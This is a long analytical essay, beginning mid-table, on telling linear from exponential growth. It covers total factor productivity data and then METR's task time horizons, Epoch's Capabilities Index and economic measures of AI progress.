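| 10 | 1.221 | 1.200 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.492 | 1.400 | 9.2 |
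| 40 | 2.226 | 1.800 | 43 |

The wait depends heavily on the growth rate. At 1 per cent growth, it doubles to 19 years. For transistor counts, which grow by 35 per cent a year, it would be about seven months if the noise were equally small. Noise matters less, since quadrupling it only doubles the wait.

Ten years is close to the minimum for TFP. If the errors grow in proportion to TFP, Jones and colleagues put the wait at about 12 years. If shocks last, the wait in this example grows to about 20 years, because the uncertainty then increases with the square root of time. A measurement error usually disappears the next year, but the effect of a new technology or a banking crisis can stay in the series and add to later shocks. In practice, the initial growth rate is also not known exactly.

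### Why a good fit proves little

Fitting a line and an exponential curve to the same past data is a poor test of which is right. Suppose TFP rises by exactly 0.025 a year, from 1.0 in 1947 to 1.9 in 1983. An exponential curve through those two endpoints grows by 1.8 per cent a year and is never more than 5 per cent below the line, so if the data were noisy, both would seem to fit well. By 2019 the line has reached 2.8 and the exponential curve 3.6, which is 29 per cent too high.

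Philippon did the same with real data. He fitted both models to US TFP from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict 1984 to 2019. The linear forecast stayed close to the actual figures, while the exponential forecast was much too high.

Even 130 years of data may not be enough to tell whether growth is exponential if the test only measures fit. Philippon fitted an exponential and a quadratic curve to US income per head since 1890, and both looked reasonable. The exponential missed the final value by about $8,000, or 13 per cent, but the error looked small on a log axis.

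### Forecasts ten years ahead

A single forecast can succeed by luck, so Philippon repeated the test for every year. One model used yearly increases and the other used growth rates. Each updated its trend estimate annually, giving 95 per cent weight to the previous year's estimate and 5 per cent to the latest change. He calls the first model additive because its increments can change slowly over time, so it need not follow a straight line. The table shows the typical (root mean square) forecast error as a share of average TFP.

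| Data | Years ahead | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| US, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The additive model had the smaller error in each of the 23 countries. After several good years, the exponential model compounded the higher growth rate for a decade, and TFP usually fell short of that projection.

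The international results are weaker evidence about technology than the US results, because many of these countries were catching up with the United States after the Second World War. Economists expect growth to slow as a country gets closer to the leader. Taiwan is Philippon's most striking case outside the 23. Its TFP rose in nearly a straight line from 0.2 in 1955 to 1 in 2017, so its growth fell from about 6.5 per cent a year to 1.3 per cent. That slowdown could have happened because Taiwan had fewer and fewer foreign methods left to adopt. The United States had less room to catch up, since it was at or near the technological frontier for most of the period.

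Constant increments don't describe every country well either. Measured in units of US TFP in 1947, Japan's average yearly increase fell from 0.029 before 1991 to 0.012 afterwards, and the euro area's fell from 0.037 to 0.016. The US figure rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027. For Philippon, a practical advantage of the additive model is that it reveals this contrast, whereas the exponential model shows a slowdown almost everywhere, which hides the difference between the United States and Japan.

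### From forecast errors to probabilities

Smaller errors favour the additive model, but they don't show how far someone who initially believed in exponential growth should change their mind. In a revised version of *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) reported a Bayesian test that starts from a low probability for his own model. The test, detailed in the 2026 paper, uses US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–46, and assigns a 90 per cent prior probability to the exponential model.

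For each year, both models use the data up to that point to give a range of possible TFP levels ten years later, with some levels more likely than others. A model's score is the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that it gave to the level that actually occurred. Let D be the additive model's total score minus the exponential model's. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the odds on the additive model by e^D. Jones and colleagues divide D by four first:

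weight on additive model = 0.1 × e^(D/4) / (0.1 × e^(D/4) + 0.9)

They do this because noisy data can easily produce a difference of 3, which ordinary updating would treat as 20-to-1 evidence.

| D | Weight, ordinary updating | Weight after dividing D by four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 69% | 19% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 94% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

The weight on the additive model stayed near 10 per cent until about the 1970s. It then climbed towards 100 per cent and, apart from a short dip in the 2000s, has stayed there. TFP grew slowly before the First World War, so the two models gave similar forecasts, and neither predicted a jump in growth around 1930. Solow's own data, for 1909 to 1949, barely change the weights, so he had no statistical reason to reject exponential growth when he wrote in 1957.

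Dividing by four also makes sense because the forecasts overlap. A ten-year forecast made in 1970 and one made in 1971 share nine years, so they are far from independent evidence. The 130 years contain only about 13 separate decades, so the final weight of nearly 1 may still be too high, although the direction of the evidence is clear.

Jones and colleagues also ran the test on the same 23 countries for 1950–2022, and the additive model did better in all but one. They name Ireland as the exception in the text, but their table of forecast errors shows Greece. The result for China was ambiguous because TFP there went from stagnation to fast growth around 1980. In a later version of the paper, they limit the main claim to the United States and call growth "conditionally additive", but still find that the international data fit the additive model and not the exponential one.

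Jones and colleagues converted professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts of labour productivity into forecasts of TFP, and these also matched the additive model much better than the exponential one. This is only weak evidence about whether the forecasters expect linear or exponential growth. They may simply have noticed that recent growth was slow, and at a growth rate of 1 per cent, compounding adds only half a per cent to a ten-year forecast.

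### Income per head can still curve upwards

Income can grow faster than linearly even when TFP grows linearly. When TFP rises, investment in machines and buildings becomes more profitable, so each worker ends up with more capital. In the standard model, if the cost of using capital stays constant, output per hour is proportional to TFP^(1/0.7), or about TFP^1.43. With TFP rising by 0.025 a year, the model gives the following figures.

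| Years | TFP | Output per hour | Added in the last 40 years | Average yearly growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 40 | 2 | 2.69 | 1.69 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 3 | 4.80 | 2.11 | 1.5% |
| 120 | 4 | 7.25 | 2.44 | 1.0% |

Living standards rise by more in each 40-year period, but the growth rate keeps falling, so growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

The third column also shows a problem with calling TFP linear. Economists often define technology as multiplying hours worked instead of total output. This "labour-augmenting" version equals ordinary TFP raised to the power of 1.43, which gives exactly the values in that column. TFP therefore behaves like a power scale, where changing the exponent keeps exponential growth exponential but can turn a straight line into a curve.

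Philippon tested several versions of TFP on US data for 1947–2019. Growth rates clearly fell, from around 2 per cent a year in the early 1950s to 0.5 per cent after 2010. Yearly increases were almost constant in two versions, ordinary TFP including gains from education and labour-augmenting TFP excluding them. He found no clear statistical reason to prefer one to the other, so the evidence against a constant growth rate is stronger than the evidence for any particular straight line. The two versions give different long-run forecasts. If ordinary TFP is linear, yearly gains in living standards keep growing without limit, but if labour-augmenting TFP is linear and education stops improving, those gains approach a fixed amount.

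### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line can't describe several centuries of growth. Philippon finds three dates at which the yearly increase in TFP jumped, using UK figures for the first two and US figures for the third. Each country's TFP is set to 1 in 1890.

| Break | Yearly increase before | Yearly increase after | New increase as a share of TFP at the break |
|---|---|---|---|
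| About 1650 (UK) | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| About 1830 (UK) | 0.0014 | 0.0058 | 0.82% |
| About 1930 (US) | 0.017 | 0.057 | 3.26% |

The UK figures are rough. Nobody has good data on hours worked for the period, so Philippon estimates TFP from income per head and assumes that hours per person stayed the same. People probably worked more after 1650, as rural households took up spinning and weaving for the market, so part of that break may reflect longer hours.

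Economists are wary of such breaks because enough of them will make almost any model fit. In a 2022 newspaper column, *Here’s the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, Philippon defends his three breaks by linking each to technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as steam power, or electricity and the internal combustion engine. The economist David Weil objects in the same column that inventions help later inventors. If one invention makes everyone 5 per cent more productive, next year's inventor works in a better laboratory.

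Philippon replies that such help usually stops after a step or two. A better microscope leads to new drugs, and the drugs improve health, but they don't help anyone build a better microscope. Exponential growth requires the later advances to help produce more of the earlier ones. He also asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. In the exponential model, US TFP would now be 58 per cent higher and output per hour about twice as high. In the linear model, the gains would be 10 and 15 per cent. He finds the exponential result implausible, and many readers will agree, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

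In *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford accepts the evidence for the twentieth century but calls the model incomplete. He is most interested in how often breaks happen and how large they are, and he asks why computers haven't caused one. Philippon suggests treating breaks as random, with a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance each year. Crawford replies that growth over the very long run has been faster than exponential, so breaks should get larger and closer together, which a fixed chance per year doesn't produce.

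Philippon's random breaks also make growth exponential on average over a long enough period. In his formula, the yearly increase after a break is a share s of the level TFP has reached by then, so later breaks bring larger increases. Averaged over all possible histories, TFP eventually grows at a rate λ that satisfies

λ² + pλ = ps

With p at 1 per cent and s at 1.5 per cent (the average of its three historical values), λ is about 0.8 per cent a year. The linear and exponential descriptions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the linear one applies between breaks and the exponential one applies to a history with many breaks.

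A forecaster mainly needs to know how likely a break is in the period ahead. At Philippon's rates, the chance of at least one break is 5 to 10 per cent over ten years and 18 to 33 per cent over 40. He forecasts that US output, with a constant population, will be 59 per cent higher in 2060 than in 2020, with a range of 42 to 76 per cent. The exponential model gives a rise of about 100 per cent, with a range of 60 to 160. His range is narrower, but it leaves out the possibility of a break. A break also takes time to recognise. Philippon notes that a forecaster using his method in 1830 would not have noticed the change until about 1850.

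### Free parameters and noise

A model with more adjustable parameters usually fits better, even when it is wrong. A simple exponential for TFP has two parameters, its growth rate and its noise level. Philippon's account of growth since 1600 has four increments and three break dates, for a total of 11 parameters if each of the four periods has its own noise level.

A simulation shows how misleading this can be. One of Philippon's critics generated artificial TFP series, each covering 133 years, that grew exponentially by an average of 0.7 per cent a year, with random shocks of about 1.1 per cent. A line with one bend consistently fitted these series better than an exponential. The shocks accumulate, so after 133 years TFP is typically about 13 per cent away from its original path. Unlike a curve with a constant growth rate, a line with a bend can follow much of this drift.

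Assumptions about noise can have an equally large effect. The usual exponential model makes shocks proportional to TFP, so as TFP rises, the yearly swings should get larger in absolute terms. In the United States, however, the standard deviation of the yearly increases barely changed, from 0.13 before the Second World War to 0.11 afterwards, while that of yearly growth rates fell from 4.9 per cent to 1.5 per cent. This pattern favours the additive model, even though the size of the shocks is a separate question from the shape of the trend.

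The same critic estimated how much the evidence depends on assumptions about noise. Under the usual assumptions, US data since 1954 were about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential one. Adding a parameter to both models that let the noise shrink steadily reduced the ratio to 1.56. Someone who initially gives linear growth a 10 per cent probability should raise it to 85 per cent on the first ratio, but only to 15 per cent on the second.

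Jones and colleagues address much of this criticism. When they gave both models two breaks at unknown dates, the weight on the additive model still ended near 1. The result was the same when the additive model had only one break and the exponential had two, and when the size of the shocks could change three times in each model. They also compared plain forecast errors, which don't depend on how well a model describes the noise. The exponential model's average squared error at ten years was more than twice the additive model's.

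These tests make it unlikely that extra breaks or shrinking noise explain the whole US result since 1890. The critic's ratio of 1.56 probably differs because the critic used a shorter period and scored each year's TFP given the year before, and the two models make almost the same prediction one year ahead. The versions with breaks seem to use the whole sample to find the break dates, so they compare the models' shapes fairly but are not forecasts anyone could have made at the time.

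The 2026 tests don't cover the breaks of 1650 and 1830. When the critic gave both models the same number of breaks and fitted them to the long UK series, the exponential did far better, though the critic warned that the software might not have found the best fit for either. Just after 1650, TFP was growing by only about 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, even with 1 per cent noise, it would take 55 years to tell a line from an exponential, so the early data do little to distinguish the two models.

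Nor do the tests rule out shapes between the two. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can reject the strong upward curve of the exponential, but not every weaker one. One equation covers the whole range:

yearly increase = c × A^φ

TFP grows linearly if φ is 0, with the square of time if φ is 0.5, and exponentially if φ is 1. Jones and colleagues think φ is close to 0 for modern TFP. A forecaster would learn more from an estimate of φ with a margin of error than from a choice between 0 and 1.

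### Doubts about TFP

TFP is a residual, so even a perfect test of its shape would depend on how statisticians measure inputs. In Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks whether TFP is "a real thing", since it depends on where statisticians draw the line between innovation and investment. If new ideas increasingly reach firms inside new machines, statisticians may record the gain as extra capital. In the earlier example, capital rose by 60 per cent and TFP by 22 per cent. If statisticians decided that the new machines were so much better that capital had risen by 100 per cent, measured TFP would have risen by only 14 per cent, even though output and the inventions behind it were the same.

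Cowen also points out that national output, unlike TFP, looked exponential in advanced economies until recently. Someone who wants to forecast incomes can test income per head directly, and should expect some upward curve whichever model of TFP is right. The statistical improvements in the 2026 paper don't address Cowen's doubts, which are about what TFP measures.

### The last two thousand years

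The period someone chooses can matter more than the test. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
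| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

Up to 1975, each doubling took on average about 55 per cent as long as the one before. In the equation above, that corresponds to a φ of about 1.9, and any φ above 1 means growth is faster than exponential. From 1975 onwards, doublings took longer again. Data for 1950–2020 would therefore show growth slower than exponential, while data from year 1 to 1975 would show growth faster than exponential.

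The two series aren't directly comparable. World output rises with population as well as with productivity, and the figures for the first 1,500 years are reconstructed from very little evidence. But population growth alone can't explain the acceleration, because growth in income per head also sped up. Crawford finds this puzzling because he knows of no single model that explains both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown.

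The post's author expects the acceleration to resume eventually, and argues that extrapolating from 40 years of slowing growth is at least as speculative as extrapolating from centuries of acceleration. A reader replied that the slowdown is new. The world economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in 1965 and by about 3.5 per cent three doublings later, whereas growth had almost always been faster after three doublings in the past. The reader suggests that the fastest growth may already be over. Nine doublings are too few to show who is right, and both are guessing whether a break like the one in 1930 will happen again.

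### A checklist for any series

1. Estimate the wait before looking at the shape. If g is the yearly growth rate and σ the noise, both as decimals, a line and an exponential are about two standard deviations apart after 2√σ / g years. If shocks last, allow at least twice as long. A shorter series can't answer the question.

2. Decide which version of the quantity to test. If people could equally well use its square or some other power, repeat the test on that version. A result of "linear" that disappears was a result about the unit.

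3. Fit each model to the early data and compare its forecasts with the later data. Repeat this from many starting dates, and remember that overlapping forecasts count as fewer pieces of evidence than their number suggests.

4. Give the models equal numbers of parameters, and count every break date. Then generate artificial data from the model that lost and run the same test on them. If it loses again on its own data, the test is biased.

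5. State how the noise behaves. Check whether the result changes when the noise can grow or shrink in both models, and compare plain forecast errors too.

6. Try several windows, including one that starts before any known break and one that starts after it. Use a window that suits the decision, since a ten-year budget and a forecast for the end of the century may need different ones.

7. Include at least one shape between a line and an exponential, such as a quadratic. If it forecasts as well as the winner, report a range of shapes.

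## The procedure applied to AI systems

The two best-known charts of AI progress cover many of the same models, but one seems to show explosive growth and the other steady improvement. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and this length doubles every few months. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 14 to 15 points a year.

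Gregory Lewis argues in his essay *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (Effective Altruism Forum, 4 August 2026) that the charts are nearly the same picture on different scales, and that neither scale measures AI capability itself.

### METR's time horizon

METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it and taking the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

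METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task length, h is the horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6, which gives the following success rates.

| Length of task | Expected success |
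|---|---|
| 1/200 of the horizon | 99% |
| 1/5 of the horizon | 80% |
| half the horizon | 65% |
| equal to the horizon | 50% |
| twice the horizon | 35% |
| five times the horizon | 20% |

A model with a 12-hour horizon should therefore succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of under four minutes, if the curve holds that far. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. Windows on Theory quotes measured figures for GPT-5 that are close to the curve, with a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes.

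METR chose task length as its metric because task length predicts well whether a model will succeed. AI systems often have the knowledge for each step of a task but struggle to carry out many steps in a row, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A long task therefore has to be one that people can't easily split up. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

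Time has a true zero, so a horizon can double. But the length of a task depends on who does it. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who don't know the project. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that specialists may be up to ten times faster. If they were ten times faster at everything, every horizon would shrink tenfold and the doubling time would stay the same. But if specialists were twice as fast on one-hour tasks and ten times as fast on 100-hour tasks, an increase in the horizon from one hour to 100 hours would be only a 20-fold increase in specialists' time, and a doubling time of four months would become about six. Growth would still be exponential, as on any power scale, but its rate would depend on whom METR timed.

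### Is the horizon's growth exponential?

METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to the data because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown the estimated ceiling could be almost anything.

The data are good enough to rule out a straight line. METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction. Even with errors that large, a straight line and an exponential that doubles every seven months are clearly distinguishable after about two years, and the data cover seven years.

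It is much harder to tell whether the pace has changed. METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with threefold before. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) and forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

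No slowdown had appeared by 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon still grows about tenfold a year.

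The longest horizons are also the least certain. Until the November update added longer tasks, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to measure its horizon, and few tasks were left that the best models couldn't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. The estimates also depend on details of the analysis, and when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent and earlier ones by less.

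### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single test is useful for only a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch links old and new tests through the models that have taken several of them, using a formula that psychologists also use for exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model two units above the test's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent, so the two models are three units apart. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores. According to Lewis, the data cover about 200 models and 50 tests, and most models have taken only a minority of the tests.

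METR's formula has the same form and uses the logarithm of a task's length as the task's difficulty. Both formulas resemble the Elo formula for chess, with a model and a test or task in place of the two players.

Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale, which put the same model at 150. The index therefore has no meaningful doubling time, but differences between scores are meaningful if the formula's curve is right for every test.

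Other curves fit just as well, though. Lewis points out that the paper introducing the index also reports a fit using a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent. One fit explained 86.4 per cent of the variation and the other 86.8 per cent. With the S-shaped curve and α at 1, going from 50 to 73 per cent and going from 88 to 95 per cent are each a gain of one unit. With a straight line of the same slope in the middle, the first gain is 0.9 units and the second only 0.3.

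Lewis accepts that another curve would show much the same broad trend. The index also correlates at about 0.97 with a ranking of the models. But he doesn't find this reassuring, because a ranking is a bad measure of speed. If a company released one large improvement as 100 small ones, the best model's rank would rise by 100 places instead of one.

Epoch has good reasons to use a single score. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the index can compare models that never took the same tests. According to Lewis, Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index, but it considers the index linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. Naam describes the index as designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities, and we can't tell from the scores which description is right.

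### The same models on both scales

The table compares the measures for four OpenAI models. The first three horizons are from Lee and the last is from Faisal, counting a working week as 40 hours. The index scores are from Epoch.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Capabilities Index | Points since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | 126 | – |
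| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.3 | 142 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 5.5 | 150 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 40 hours | 9.2 | 167 | 41 |

As the horizon rose 600-fold and the index rose by 41 points, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a rise of between 4 and 5 points in the index throughout. Naam gives a similar rule of about five points per doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. The index therefore behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, Naam's rule implies about three doublings a year, or one every four months, which is close to METR's estimate.

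Lewis finds the same relationship within METR's own data. Each additional 6 per cent of tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon. If a model that completes 50 per cent of the tasks has a horizon of one hour, one that completes 62 per cent should have a horizon of about four hours. A chart of the percentage completed looks much like a chart of the horizon on a log axis, with a straight line up to about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards.

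Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. He then shows that if hours were units of capability, this 426-minute increase would be a larger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the increase is log₂(719/293) ≈ 1.3, which corresponds to about 8 additional percentage points of tasks completed.

The two horizons are too uncertain for the exact comparison to mean much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5, which overlaps with the interval for Opus 4.6. But the argument doesn't depend on these two models, because any quantity that grows exponentially adds more in slightly over one doubling time than in all its earlier history. This sounds reasonable for transistors, because factories did make more of them, but absurd for capability, because few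 people believe that an hour of task length is a fixed amount of ability.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the time people need to solve problems. That time grows exponentially as problems get steadily harder, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of the time a more able person takes. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions fit this pattern fairly well. If he is right, steady improvement in a model would produce exponential growth in its horizon.

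Someone could equally say that a pupil who goes from multiplication tables to a doctorate has become many thousands of times better at mathematics. The data fit both descriptions. If levels of capability can be ranked but do not differ by definite amounts, as Michell's objection would allow, neither description is correct.

### The acceleration of 2024

Both measures began to rise faster around 2024, but Lewis doubts that their agreement is independent confirmation that progress sped up. Companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, around the time researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. He calculates that tests released from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. If the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will look faster on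 the new tests.

METR's tasks have a similar division. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take a person a few seconds or minutes, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, its score on single steps barely changes, but its chance of completing a task with 100 such steps rises from 37 to 61 per cent. Lewis finds that the trend in METR's scores steepens at about the point where models have solved the short tasks and start solving the long ones.

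The division also explains why changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its horizon by about 25 per cent. A single curve has to fit both groups of tasks, and perfect results on the short ones make it steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The new tests may be sharper, and the formula may have corrected for that properly. The blogger joelbkr, a colleague of the researchers behind METR's chart, also doubts that reinforcement learning made AI progress faster in general. He suspects that companies increasingly train models on the kinds of tasks METR uses, because both the training and METR's tests need results that a computer can check. The measured gains would be real but limited to those kinds of tasks. He also notes that the series had only about 20 effective data points, too few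 to tell a change of trend from noise. The continued fast growth reported in November makes noise a less likely explanation, but it doesn't count against sharper tests or training on similar tasks.

A more recent claim of acceleration has the same weakness. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a METR investigation's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's summary was that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. Changing the index's zero or unit wouldn't affect the 1.9. But if a point near the top of the scale represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, progress did not speed up. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research,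 while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

### Working time as the natural unit

The best argument for reading the horizon literally is that employers pay for labour by the hour. An AI system that can take over an eight-hour job instead of a four-hour one might be worth twice as much, regardless of how much its intelligence has changed. On this view, the horizon measures useful work, which is growing exponentially.

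Lewis thinks this helps a little, but METR warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as a day's work. METR's test tasks are clearly specified and a computer can check the results, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

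Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at their employees' real tasks to estimate the 80 per cent horizon at each company. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If the factor stayed constant, the horizon on real work would trail METR's chart by about 20 months but double at the same rate. Windows on Theory expects something like this and calls the constant factor a "messiness tax". Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart predicts. If that continues, the chart will overstate both the speed of progress and its level. But four months is only long enough for about one doubling on METR's chart.

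### Progress per unit of computing

Time-horizon measurements go back only to 2019. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) covers a longer period with an index built from the best published results on 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset. The index rises when someone improves on a result and when researchers introduce a new test. It doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents double every ten years and computing power doubles every two.

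They explain the slower growth of papers and patents with a standard economic formula:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a constant. The exponents come from research organizations, which spend about 80 per cent of the value they produce on pay. If only computing power grows, output doubles when K has grown 32-fold, which takes five doublings, or ten years.

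The index of results grows faster than this, probably because computing for AI has grown faster than computing in general. The computing used to train leading models doubles every six months, so five doublings take 2.5 years, which matches the index. The match is encouraging, but the index covers only 14 yearly observations. It also depends on how many tests researchers publish, so some of its growth may come from growth in the field.

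Douglas and Verstyuk report a similar doubling time for chess programs. That figure makes sense for the odds of winning, which doubled about every three years, but not for the Elo ratings themselves.

Another kind of chart plots a model's score against the cost of running it, with cost on a log axis. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised AI companies' use of these charts, because a straight line on them means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor. The charts can also make a more expensive model look like a better one. If a new model scores 20 points more than the old one but costs 100 times as much to run, the old model might also have gained 20 points if the same amount had been spent on running it. A fair comparison uses both models' scores at the same cost.

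Windows on Theory estimates that the cost of any given level of performance falls at least tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to a score, a customer with a fixed budget gains at least 10 points a year as prices fall. The exponential fall in price therefore gives the customer linear progress.

### Revenue and productivity

Money has a true zero and a common unit, so doubling revenue has a clear meaning. Lewis considers economic metrics the least bad summary of AI progress because they measure something people care about directly. He says AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to detect.

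But revenue measures what customers pay, not how capable the systems are. If the price of a task falls tenfold and customers buy five times as many, revenue halves while AI does five times as much work. Revenue can also rise because a company takes customers from a rival. And revenue can't keep growing much faster than the economy for long. A reader of Lewis's essay observed that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. A company with $50 billion of revenue that grew tenfold a year would pass $100 trillion, roughly the world's output, in 3.3 years.

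Productivity is closer to what most employers want to know, but it is harder to measure. Over 2025 and 2026, while horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers first found a 20 per cent loss of productivity and later, with many caveats, a 20 per cent gain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. People's own estimates can be far higher. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, although METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

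METR has also proposed a measure in dollars called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Unlike a test score, this measure includes the cost of running the AI and its experiments. So far it covers only one project, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

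### Choosing a measure for a decision

Several of these measures are good enough for a particular decision, even though none of them measures capability in general.

| Decision | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several models to try first | Epoch's index, as a ranking | may not match the buyer's own tasks |
| When to prepare for AI that can do week-long software projects | METR's horizon, with its margin of error | covers only clearly specified tasks |
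| How much work to hand over without checking | success rates on the organization's own tasks | takes time to collect |
| How to divide a research budget between AI and staff | expenditure horizon | tested on one project |
| How to fund AI research over decades | Douglas and Verstyuk's index | rises when researchers add tests |
| How much data-centre capacity to build | revenue and use | depends on prices |
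| Whether to expand support for the unemployed | employment by occupation | slow to show a change |

Employment figures show a change only after it has happened, so a ministry that needs early warning may have to use the horizon as well. Forecasters often pick a threshold, such as a horizon of one month, and extrapolate when models will reach it. The extrapolation can be sound even if the threshold is arbitrary. If the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of about 170 hours in about two more doublings, or a little over seven months. Someone still has to show that a one-month horizon would put people out of work, and the records from OpenAI and Google give reason to doubt that it would.

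Some decisions are better made without a general score. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing examples of what different models produce. Lewis gives similar advice about cybersecurity. An insurer that wants to know whether AI has made attacks more dangerous can look at the number of incidents, the reported software flaws and the price of insurance.
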